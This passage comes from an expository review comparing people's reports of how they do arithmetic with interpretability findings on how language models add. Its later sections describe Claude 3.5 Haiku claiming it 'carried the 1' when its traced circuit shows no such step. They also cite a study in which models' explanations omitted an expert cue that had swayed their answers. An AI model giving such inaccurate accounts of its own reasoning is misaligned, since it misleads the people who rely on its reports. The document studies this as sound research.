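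The researchers designed SCADS* to produce these patterns, so its success shows only that a simple rule can make reports lag behind use. It does not show that children's reports depend on the number of uses multiplied by duration. One could test that by teaching children new strategies that take different lengths of time and checking whether they report the slower ones sooner.

If SCADS* is even roughly right, researchers who infer strategies from behaviour can easily count too many, as with the five patterns, or too few. For example, the simulation sometimes solved 18+16−16 as 18−16+16, which takes as long as ordinary computation. Siegler and Araya point out that children may have done this too without anyone noticing, because neither their solution times nor their explanations would have revealed it.

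Whether a report is accurate can also depend on how finely a researcher describes the process. A child solving 8+5−5 might add 8 and 5 on her fingers, put five fingers down all at once, and say, "I added five and took it away." Her report fairly describes what she did with her hands, but in SCADS*, the answer comes from noticing that the two fives are equal. A researcher has to decide which level of description the report must match before marking it right or wrong. The same is true when comparing a language model's report with a circuit.

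### Is an instant answer a remembered one?

If quick procedures are hard to report, adults may be wrong about how they solve the simplest sums. Barrouillet and Thevenot suspected this from students' solution times, but they did not ask the students how they solved the sums, so some students might have been counting deliberately.

Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, tried to close this gap. They had 90 students in Geneva solve all 81 sums from 1+1 to 9+9 six times each. A week later, the students solved every sum once more and reported their strategy for each one. The researchers then focused on 51 students who reported retrieval for all 12 sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, and for at least 90% of all sums up to 10.

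If these students were simply remembering the answers, their times should have depended little on the size of the numbers, least of all for the tiny sums they had practised most. The tiny sums turned out to be the ones where size mattered most:

| Sums that students said they remembered | Extra time per unit of the total |
|---|---|
| Two different numbers from 1 to 4, such as 2+3 | 47 ms |
| Ties, from 1+1 to 5+5 | 8 ms |
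| 1 and a number from 5 to 9, such as 7+1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10, such as 3+6 | −5 ms (no reliable effect) |

For the first group of sums, times rose by about 45 milliseconds for each unit added to either number. The rise was steeper for the students with the lowest scores on working memory tests (70 milliseconds per unit of the total) than for those with the highest (29 milliseconds). For the other groups of sums, the rise did not differ reliably between these students. Uittenhove and colleagues concluded that students solve the tiny sums in a series of very quick steps.

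One theory is that a person adding 3 and 2 represents the first number as three items and matches them one by one to 1, 2 and 3 in a memorised number sequence. The person then represents the second number as two items and matches them to 4 and 5. People can attend to only about four items at once, which would explain why this process stops working for larger numbers. The process runs automatically, so the person notices only the answer.

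The experimenters had described retrieval as remembering an answer that "comes spontaneously to your mind", so students who counted in this way could honestly have chosen that description.

The researchers collected the reports in a separate session so that the questions could not affect the timed answers. As a result, each report describes an attempt at the sum that they did not time. That could matter, because people do not always solve the same sum the same way. In an earlier study by Siegler and Shrager, about a third of children switched strategy when they saw the same single-digit sum twice in close succession.

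Chen and Campbell, in *“Compacted” procedures for adults' simple addition*, reanalysed the published averages and found several problems with the theory. If people count through both numbers, 1+4 and 2+3 should take equally long, because both need five steps. The 51 students took 795 milliseconds on average for 1+4 and 4+1, but 843 for 2+3 and 3+2. Chen and Campbell also found it odd that people would automate counting through both numbers, since children usually abandon it for the min strategy.

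Chen and Campbell also dispute that anything changes at four. When they left out sums that include a 1, times rose in an almost straight line from totals of 5 to totals of 8. That range includes 2+6 and 3+5, which should be too large for the fast counting process. Times then fell for totals of 9 and 10. They attribute this drop to the well-known ease of sums that make 10, which they think may extend to sums that make 9.

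Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?*, reply that the boundary at four disappears only if one ignores sums that total 9 or 10. They report that when one of the numbers is 1, solution times rise up to 4+1, drop at 5+1, and then vary without a clear pattern. They also found no sign that sums making 10 were special, since students solved them no faster than sums making 9.

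They argue that if being close to 10 made 9 easier, it should also make 11 easier, but sums making 11 took much longer than sums making 10. They put the difference at almost three seconds, which looks like a mistake because the 2016 averages differ by about 0.3 seconds. The comparison is also not very strong. Students reported retrieval for only about a quarter of the non-tie sums above 10, so slower methods could account for much of the gap.

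In the retrieval model that Chen and Campbell prefer, similar facts in memory interfere with one another, making some answers slower to retrieve. Thevenot and Barrouillet object that the model fits only the tiny sums, because it also predicts a similar rise in response times for the other small sums, where the students' times were flat.

The 2020 reply does not explain why 1+4 is faster than 2+3, and the retrieval model does not easily explain the flat times. Both sides rely mainly on the same few dozen averages, so a different kind of measurement would probably help more than another reanalysis. The evidence that adults are wrong when they say "I just knew it" is much weaker than the evidence that the children in Siegler and Stern's study misreported their method. Those children answered far too fast to have used the method they reported.

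### Instructions that change the report

In 1996 LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz asked adults how they solved simple sums. The adults often reported methods other than retrieval, especially for totals above 10. In 2001 Kirk and Ashcraft tested how far such reports depend on what the experimenter says beforehand, by giving adults instructions that favoured either retrieval or other strategies. Both the adults' reports and their performance shifted in the direction of the instructions. For this reason, Uittenhove and colleagues kept their questions away from the timed trials.

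Performance changed along with the reports, so some people probably did solve the sums differently, and their reports may have been accurate. The instructions would then have changed the method people used, and even accurate reports would give a misleading picture of how people add when nobody has primed them. If only the reports had changed, the obvious conclusion would be that people were saying what the experimenter seemed to want.

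Robinson found that third graders took equally long whether or not they had to explain each answer afterwards. This is consistent with Kirk and Ashcraft's result, because Robinson compared asking for explanations with not asking, while Kirk and Ashcraft varied what the instructions suggested. A neutral question after the answer may do little harm even if leading instructions beforehand do a lot.

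Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol (2007), in *Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition*, responded with a test that uses neither reports nor solution times. People solve a sum and then try to recognise the numbers in it. Working out an answer means breaking up the original numbers and replacing them with partial results, which should make them harder to recognise than if the person had retrieved the answer. The test indicated that adults often do not retrieve the answers to sums with medium-sized numbers, as LeFevre and colleagues' participants had said. In a second experiment, highly skilled adults did appear to retrieve the answers to the same sums. So the reports in the 1996 study seem to have been right on this point, despite the doubts about how the researchers obtained them.

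### Reports built from common theories

The children who said they had calculated 18+16−16 gave the explanation anyone would guess from looking at the problem. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often explain their own behaviour this way. When asked why they did something, they give a cause that seems plausible under theories of behaviour widely shared in their culture, without observing the process in their minds.

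In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the researchers suggested it.

Nisbett and Wilson also compared people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders who had only a description of the situation. The explanations and guesses were often very similar, including when both were wrong. If an outsider could have produced the same report, the report is not evidence that the person observed anything about their own thinking.

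Ericsson and Simon replied that people in these studies had to infer an answer instead of remembering one, because they were asked for information they had never attended to. In their theory, people can report what was in short-term memory while they did the task. These reports are most reliable when people give them during the task or immediately afterwards, and when the question is about one particular trial. A shopper attends to the stockings, not to how their position affects her judgement. That effect shows up only when many shoppers are compared, so she could not have noticed it by attending to her own choice. Someone adding 36 and 59 mentally has to keep 15 or 80 in mind for a moment, and so should be able to report it.

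Both positions accept that people cannot report some of their mental processes, but they differ over how much of ordinary thinking people can report. On slow counting, the evidence favours Ericsson and Simon. Children's reports matched the trials whose times fitted the min strategy too well for the children to have relied only on a common theory of how people add.

Siegler and Stern's results are harder for Ericsson and Simon to explain. The experimenter asked about a particular problem immediately after the child had solved it, much as Ericsson and Simon recommend, and for a few trials most children still gave a false report. Ericsson and Simon could say that noticing two equal numbers happens too quickly to leave anything in short-term memory. But if the only evidence that a person did not attend to something is that they failed to report it, no result could count against the theory.

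The rule in SCADS* avoids this problem, because a researcher can measure how long a strategy takes and how often someone has used it without asking them. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that adults count without knowing it. In the simulation, every use of a strategy makes it easier to report, and educated adults have probably solved 2+3 thousands of times. Ericsson and Simon expected practice to have the opposite effect, because well-practised steps become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory. Uittenhove and colleagues' theory depends on this. Perhaps a method is hard to report when it is new, easier for some time, and hard again once it is automatic. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same learners from their first use of a strategy through years of practice.

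## How do language models add when they answer at once?

Researchers have studied how language models add without written working by intervening directly on several models during the calculation. They have arrived at five main descriptions of the process. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic an open problem. Some of the descriptions probably concern the same mechanism at different levels of detail. Others conflict on what happens when a column adds up to ten or more, which matters for judging whether a model's report that it carried the one is accurate.

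### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the prompt "calc: 36+59=", and Ameisen and colleagues give the details in a companion methods paper. The circuit computes the sum's approximate size and its exact last digit in parallel.

To find the last digit, the circuit starts with features that are active because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These activate a *lookup feature* for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

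The path for the size of the sum has the same structure but uses less exact features. A feature for "add something near 57" leads to a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92". These labels don't add up exactly because each stands for an approximate range. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish a path of medium precision, so their fuller diagram has three paths.

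The circuit then combines the last digit, 5, with the estimate, 92. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is three away from 92 and 85 is seven away, so 95 fits best. If the last digit is right, the estimate only has to be within five of the true sum.

The diagram for Haiku has no step that carries a one. The model doesn't need it, because the estimate of the sum's size already includes the extra ten from 6+9.

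To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded the feature's activity at the equals sign. An *operand plot* shows this activity on a square grid, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because sums with the same total lie on a diagonal. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" appears as a set of parallel diagonals. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 should appear as 200 points, 100 for each order of the two last digits.

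The plot completely describes a feature's behaviour for sums in this range. When the researchers relied only on the texts that activate a feature, they mistakenly identified a lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a general "sum ends in 5" feature, which would also be active for 7+8.

Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs a lookup step. A neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose the first number *a* contributes u(a) to that total and the second number *b* contributes v(b). Then

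[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If the neuron is active for both 1+4 and 2+3, both totals on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. That means the neuron is also active for at least one of 1+3 and 2+4, neither of which makes 5. So no neuron can be active for all the pairs that make 5, and only those, in a single step from the two numbers. It needs an intermediate step, which lookup features provide.

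### What happens when researchers interfere with the circuit

Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram on the original model by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the last-digit features of either number weakened the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the size features weakened the size path but not the last-digit path. The two paths are therefore at least partly independent.

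Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model output 98, and suppressing "ends in 9" made it output 91. Both results show that the last digit can change while the tens digit stays correct. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact digits. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had used the 9 twice, but the same logic would predict 92 instead of 91 for the other result.

Lindsey and colleagues ran a more convincing test on a prompt that didn't look like a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicts 1995 as the publication year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959+36, and the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active. When the researchers replaced it with the lookup feature for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, the wrong year they had predicted.

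The same lookup feature is active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 of the hour. The model evidently uses this part of the circuit for many kinds of addition.

For addition, the researchers could also examine the feature connections that stay the same whatever the prompt, and they found the same overall structure across two-digit sums. For example, features for "say a number ending in 5" receive input from the lookup features for 6+9 and 7+8.

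They also traced the answer Claude gave when a user asked "What is 36+59?" in a chat and requested a one-word reply, and found the same set of features. Claude then explained its method in the same chat, so its explanation can be compared with the circuit behind that answer.

### Numbers as positions on a circle

Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) starts with how a model represents numbers. One of the models they studied was GPT-J, an older open model. They found that its activations place each number on several circles at once. On a circle with *period* 10, counting from 0 to 9 goes round once and 10 is back at the start, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position. The activations also encode the number's size along a line. A point that goes round a circle while moving along a line traces a *helix*, which is how the researchers describe the representation.

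On a circle, adding is rotating. A number n on a circle with period T sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. With period 10, 36 is at 216° after whole turns are removed, and 59 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at 180°, the position of 5. This is the same as working out that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, and researchers call it the *Clock* algorithm. The position of the sum follows from the positions of the two numbers by standard formulas such as

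cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Ameisen and colleagues report that a model keeps much of its ability to add when researchers preserve only the parts of its activations that encode a number's size and its position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. This description is incomplete because circles cannot describe some important features in Haiku that respond to numbers starting with particular digits, such as 9 or 95.

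In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported a specific place where a model adds in this way. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an "addition module" in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. The module works out several remainders in parallel. For 36+59, the calculation would be:

| Divide by | Remainder of 36 | Remainder of 59 | Remainder of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
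| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last row alone gives the answer, and Goodfire calls it an open question why the model also uses the other rows. It suspects that large circles are imprecise. On the circle with period 100, 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart, while on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. The small circles can therefore correct a rough reading from the large one, much as the last digit corrects the size estimate in Haiku.

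The module also works with months and days. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Individual neurons have very similar patterns of activity across these tasks. When Goodfire changed the sum on all the circles at once, the month in the model's answer changed accordingly.

Goodfire had to make the circles many times larger than normal to get this effect, and it describes its account as incomplete for that reason. An exaggerated signal can change an answer even if the normal signal contributes little, so the experiment shows that later layers can use the module's output, but not how much they usually depend on it.

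### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had argued that models add in a less orderly way, with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might be active when the result lies between 200 and 290, and another when the result leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 5. Others respond to patterns in the digits, or to the two numbers being equal. According to *All for One* (2025), each heuristic works only over a limited range of inputs.

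Such neurons can produce an exact answer because their effects add up. Suppose one neuron supports every result from 90 to 99, another supports multiples of 5, and a third supports odd numbers. Only 95 gets support from all three. No single neuron calculates the answer, and the process doesn't resemble a sequence of steps.

The 2024 study covered mainly sums written in symbols. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked whether models use the same neurons for word problems and Python code. They studied three Llama models, the largest being Llama 3 8B. For each format, they used activation patching to rank neurons by their effect on the model's answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

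Switching off these shared neurons quickly destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers also tried keeping the shared neurons and switching off the others in the later layers. When they considered roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer for each format, the models added almost as well as the full models did. Both tests left the attention components and the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons are only the last part of the process.

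Naganna and colleagues also found problems that a model solved in one format but got wrong in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit in both attempts, and that the failures come from the state of that circuit.

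The 97% result may show only that the formats share a way of representing answers, not that they share a way of calculating them. The copied activations come from layer 16 onwards, and in Llama 3 8B the answer is already readable from layer 19. The researchers may therefore have been copying a finished answer into the failed attempt.

The neurons' roles also partly overlapped across formats. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared neurons received exactly the same labels in all three formats. About four in five labels for symbolic sums were about the result rather than the numbers being added, which is consistent with many of these neurons acting late in the calculation.

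### A separate circuit for each digit

*Modular Arithmetic* finds more order in the same kind of neurons. The researchers gave models sums of three-digit numbers that required no carrying and looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column. For example, a neuron belongs to the ones circuit if its activity is similar for 157+431 and 237+361, which both have 7+1 in the ones column.

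To test the circuits, the researchers replaced one circuit's activity with its activity from another sum. For instance, while Llama 3 8B solved 347+231=578, they gave its ones circuit the activity from 261+512=773. The model answered 573, which has the first two digits of 578 and the last digit of 773.

That is the ideal outcome, and it didn't happen every time. The table shows how often the intervention changed the intended digit and left the other two alone:

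| Model | Ones | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The researchers tried seven cut-offs for deciding which neurons belonged to a circuit and reported the best result for each circuit, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The circuits are also large. In an average layer of Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons belonged to at least one of them. Even so, when an intervention changed the answer, it usually changed only the intended digit, although intervening on so much of the network would be expected to disturb all three.

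The researchers then tested whether the ones circuit also passes on the carry. They again started with 347+231, but copied the ones circuit's activity from 347+415, where 7+5 makes 12. If the circuit passed on the carried one, the answer should become 582, but the probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. So in Llama 3 8B, the ones circuit supplies the digit 2 without the carry. They suggest that a separate mechanism handles carrying, but did not identify it.

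### A model that carries

Llama 3 outputs a three-digit answer as a single token, so it has to work out all the digits in one forward pass. Gemma 2 and Mistral-7B output one digit per token, from left to right. To solve 147+255, they have to output the 4 of 402 first, although it depends on a carry that starts in the ones column. People adding on paper avoid this difficulty by starting with the ones.

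Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that the models deal with this by taking only the next column into account. Suppose the two digits in that column add up to t. The rule for the carry is then:

- If t is 10 or more, carry one.
- If t is 8 or less, carry nothing.
- If t is 9, guess, because the answer depends on a column further to the right.

For 147+293, the tens column gives 4+9=13, so the model can add one to the hundreds. For 147+255, it gives 4+5=9, and the rule doesn't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4. The models' errors do cluster in sums like the second, although Gemma 2 9B makes fewer errors on them than guessing would produce.

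The researchers also looked for later digits using *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's activations. While Gemma 2 9B and Mistral were producing the hundreds digit, the probes identified the tens digit of the answer much better than the ones digit, for which their accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer. This fits a rule that uses only the next column. However, probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so the result doesn't prove that the ones digit is absent.

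The strongest evidence comes from an intervention on Gemma 2 9B. While the model was solving 347+231, whose answer starts with 5, the researchers replaced the activity of its tens circuit with that circuit's activity from 347+482, where 4+8 produces a carry. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points and that of 6 rose by 48.8, as expected if the replacement added a carry to the hundreds digit.

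Gemma 2 9B therefore has a component that carries. If the model said that it had carried a one, it could be right about that step, even though it doesn't add the columns from right to left as children learn to. The same explanation can be false for a different model.

Llama 3 may do something similar when an answer is too long for one token. It splits six-digit answers into two groups of three digits, and its errors suggest that it looks only one digit ahead when it produces the first group. But Baeumel and colleagues tested the carry circuit by intervention only in Gemma 2 9B, so the evidence for Llama 3 is weaker.

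### Where the accounts disagree

The clearest way to compare the accounts is to ask what happens to the extra ten from 6+9:

| Account | Models | Where the extra ten comes from in 36+59 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and last digit | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The estimate of the size includes it |
| Circles and remainders | GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B | The remainder after division by 100 includes it |
| Many narrow rules | Llama 3 models | Neurons for ranges of results include it |
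| A circuit for each digit | Llama 3, OLMo 2 | A separate mechanism, not yet identified, has to add it |
| One-digit lookahead | Gemma 2, Mistral-7B | The model estimates it from the ones column before it outputs the 9 |

Several of these accounts could still describe the same mechanism. For example, a neuron that is active for even results follows a simple rule, tracks the remainder after division by 2, and helps determine the last digit. *Modular Arithmetic* reports such a neuron in the ones circuit of Llama 3 8B, and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. This small, informal check suggests that the narrow rules may be parts of the digit circuits. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that resemble both the heuristic neurons and the neurons in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study. They call the result a "graph of heuristics" because the rules build on one another.

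The locations are also consistent. In Llama 3 8B, *Modular Arithmetic* reports that information about the two numbers reaches the final position at about layers 15 and 16, and Naganna and colleagues could read the answer from layer 19. Goodfire's addition module is in layer 18 of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. The module may do the central calculation, and neurons in later layers may turn its result into a particular token. If this is right, the circle and heuristic accounts are compatible, but confirming it would require studying all these components in one model.

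The disagreement over carrying is harder to resolve. Llama has to carry the extra ten from one column to the next if it adds each column separately, but not if it uses remainders after division by 100. The experiment that produced 572 doesn't show which method Llama uses. It shows that the ones circuit doesn't pass on a carry, but the tens circuit could compute the correct digit itself from both complete numbers. The researchers also chose the neurons using sums without carrying, so their selection could not pick out neurons that specialise in carrying.

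A better test would use two sums with the same tens digits, only one of which needs a carry, such as 342+231=573 and 347+235=582. A researcher could copy the activity of the tens circuit from the second sum into the first. If the answer changed to 583, the tens circuit would already include the carry, but if it stayed at 573, the carry would have to come from elsewhere.

Other differences probably reflect real differences between models. Gemma has to choose the first digit before it outputs the rest, so it needs an early signal about carrying. A model that outputs the whole answer at once can combine several kinds of information about the complete sum. Training and size may also matter. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently. Evidence from Claude itself is therefore much more useful than evidence from Llama or Gemma for judging what Claude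 said about 36+59.

### How reliable is a circuit as a standard of comparison?

The evidence from Claude also has weaknesses. The largest stand-in the researchers trained for Haiku failed to reproduce part of the activity of the MLP components, with a normalised error of 21.7%. The diagrams represent the missing activity as *error nodes*, which influence other parts of the diagram, but researchers cannot say what these nodes stand for or where their activity comes from. The missing activity could in principle include a step that carries a one.

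The interventions reduce this worry, but less than they first appear to. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their method almost guarantees some of the predicted effects. If the diagram shows a direct connection from one feature to another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second. Effects further along the diagram, especially changes in the model's answer, are more informative. So the change from 1995 to 1998 is better evidence than the weakening of the lookup feature when "ends in 6" is suppressed.

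The researchers also often had to push features well beyond their normal range, and they usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect. Their results therefore support the broad structure of the circuit more strongly than its details. We can reasonably conclude that Haiku works out the sum's last digit and approximate size along separate paths, but we can be less sure that it never represents a carry in any form.

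The published examples are also a selected sample, because the tracing method gives insight into only a minority of prompts and Lindsey and colleagues published cases where it had worked. Addition is one of the easiest tasks to interpret, since operand plots show exactly what each feature does. But to test a model's reports sum by sum, researchers need a readable circuit for every sum, including those where the model does something unusual. If they can read only the simpler circuits, they will test the reports on an unrepresentative set of answers.

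Studies that average over many prompts avoid relying on a single case, but they can mix different methods together. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrates this with two unrelated tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. One was addition. The other was remembering which object was in which box. The researchers measured each circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the model's normal performance that remains when only the circuit is left working normally:

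faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term is a score for how much higher the model rates the right answer than a particular wrong one, and the baseline is the score with no working circuit. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks depend on different components. When the researchers searched for a single circuit using an equal mixture of both tasks, it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Someone who saw only those last two scores could have wrongly concluded that the model uses the same mechanism for both tasks.

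The same could happen within addition, if a model uses one method for some sums and another for the rest. The researchers compared five pairs of addition tasks that differed in features such as the number of terms. For three pairs, the circuit found with either task also worked for the other. For the other two, only one of the circuits worked for both tasks. In one comparison, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit for sums of two could not handle three. These results are much weaker evidence of separate methods than the researchers found for some other tasks.

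A high average score doesn't show that a model solves every sum in the same way. Siegler dealt with the same problem in children's solution times by sorting the trials, and researchers can likewise group sums with similar circuits before averaging.

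## What do models say they did, and does it match the circuit?

In the best-known comparison between a model's explanation and its circuit, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36+59 in one word, and Claude answered "95". The user then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" Claude replied that it had first added the ones (6+9=15), "carried the 1", and then added the tens (3+5+1=9).

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the circuit behind the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=". The second trace matters because a model could add one way in a chat and another way after "calc:". Without it, the researchers would have compared an explanation of one computation with the circuit for another. Uittenhove and colleagues' study of students has this weakness, since each student described an attempt that nobody had timed.

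### Checking the explanation clause by clause

Claude's explanation makes several claims, and some are more accurate than others:

| What Claude said | What the traced circuit contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It added the ones, 6 and 9 | A lookup feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | Right |
| This made 15 | A feature for "the sum ends in 5" | Right about the 5, unsettled about the ten |
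| It carried the 1 | No such step | Probably false |
| It then added the tens, 3+5+1 | A parallel path that estimates the size of the whole sum | False |

The circuit does combine the two last digits. It is less clear whether the model ever represented 15. The "sum ends in 5" feature is active for any such sum, so it doesn't distinguish 15 from 5. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 gives later layers enough information to compute the carry, but the diagram doesn't show them doing so.

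The claim about carrying is harder to judge. The diagram has no carrying step, but it leaves out part of the model's activity, and the published interventions don't test for carrying. The swap that turned 1995 into 1998 doesn't settle the question because it brought in the lookup feature for 9 and 9, which also add up to more than ten, so a model that carried would have given the same answer.

A lookup feature for 1 and 3 would make a better replacement. If a researcher swapped it in while Haiku was adding 36 and 59, the last digit should become 4. If the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones, the carry should disappear and the answer should be 84. If it depends instead on the separate estimate of about 92, the answer should be 94, the nearest number ending in 4.

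The evidence is strongest against the last claim, because the researchers found what the model did instead. It estimated the sum from the approximate sizes of both numbers. This path runs in parallel with the last-digit path and does not add 3, 5 and 1. Claude's explanation omits the estimate, although the tens digit depends on it.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude lacks "metacognitive" insight into how it adds. That goes a little further than their evidence, because they traced how Claude produced the answer but not how it produced the explanation. The exchange shows that Claude misdescribed its method, but doesn't rule out that it had information about the method to draw on.

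### Learning to add and learning to explain

The researchers suggest that the explanation and the circuit differ because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. Neither process rewarded an explanation for matching the model's own method.

This hypothesis is plausible, but one exchange can't test it. If it is right, models that add in different ways should give much the same textbook explanation, whether or not they carry digits. Learning to explain addition separately from learning to do it doesn't guarantee inaccurate reports. Children learn to talk about addition partly from their teachers, yet their reports of counting agree well with how long they take to solve problems.

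A finding from October 2026 might seem to support the researchers' suggestion. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five open models. Some tasks were arithmetic, such as working out 2×1+3, and others tested language, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". Kisako and colleagues measured how many connections each pair of circuits shared, and whether the circuit for one task could do the other.

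Models used similar circuits for sums written in digits and sums written in words. But their arithmetic circuits had little in common with their circuits for grammar or word meaning, and neither kind worked well on the other's tasks. This was true even when both tasks involved working out the structure of an expression, such as finding the first operation in 6+2×5 or the key word in a short sentence.

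None of these tasks required a model to explain how it had reached an answer. Such an explanation describes arithmetic in words and contains small sums, so a model may well use its arithmetic circuits to write it. The most similar task was to write an expression in words without calculating it. The circuits for this task differed from those for calculation, but under one definition of a circuit they could still solve the sums reasonably well.

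Separate circuits can also exchange information. People use different parts of the brain to see a cup and to say "cup", yet they still name it correctly. Kisako and colleagues note that a few shared connections may have a large effect. Their finding is compatible with Lindsey and colleagues' suggestion but hardly tests it.

A more direct test is to change something that caused the answer and check whether the explanation changes too. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tried this by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

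When the model wrote those explanations, it may have ignored the cue, or it may have used the cue without mentioning it. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh changed patterns of activity that seemed to represent the cue. In the most promising case, this clearly affected what the model was likely to write next. But Eftekharizadeh also used the same method to find a pattern in scrambled data. That pattern could not represent the cue, yet changing it produced 61% to 76% of the effect.

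For three of the models, no result held up under this kind of check. The fourth passed one test, but Eftekharizadeh compared changes of different sizes. So we still don't know whether the explanations drew on the real cause of the answer. The same is true of Claude's explanation of 36+59. To find out, researchers would have to change the traces of the addition while leaving "95" in the text, and see whether Claude's explanation changed.

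### Could "carrying" be right at a coarser level?

Someone might defend Claude by saying that carrying just means including the extra ten from 6+9, which the size estimate does. A report can be accurate without mentioning features, just as a child can accurately say "I counted" without mentioning brain cells.

A model's account of its computation can reasonably be coarse, but it still has to make predictions. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) sets out what an algorithm must predict to describe a network correctly. Each intermediate value in the algorithm has to correspond to some part of the network's activity. If a researcher replaces that part with the state it had on another problem, the output has to change as the algorithm predicts.

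*MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, applies this idea to carrying in two-digit sums. The algorithm has one intermediate value, the carry c:

- c = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and otherwise c = 0
- number of tens in the answer = first tens digit + second tens digit + c
- last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones

In 17+25, the carry, c, is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30+47, c is 0. Using that 0 as the carry in 17+25 would give 32. If a model carries, we should therefore be able to change its answer from 42 to 32 by copying some part of its activity from 30+47 into 17+25.

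The researchers tried several methods for finding such a part and counted how often the model's answer after the swap matched the algorithm's. The best match rate was 44% for a Gemma 2 model, which they describe as chance, and 65% for a Llama 3.1 model, which they call a faint sign of success. Even an intervention that has no effect will sometimes match, because two sums often have the same carry, in which case the answer should stay the same.

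These models may have no carry, or, as the researchers suggest, they may represent it in a form too complicated for these methods to isolate. The evidence of carrying is better in small models. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports that 29 of them, all accurate at addition, compute a separate carry for each digit. "I carried the 1" would be a fair description of what those models do, so the standard can be met.

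In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), probes of a model's activations detected the carries in three-digit sums with nearly perfect accuracy by layer 19. This is limited evidence that the model uses carries to compute the sum, because the sum becomes readable at about the same layer, and the carries can be worked out from the two numbers and their sum. However, the probes' accuracy begins to rise around layer 14, so some of the carry information may appear before the answer does.

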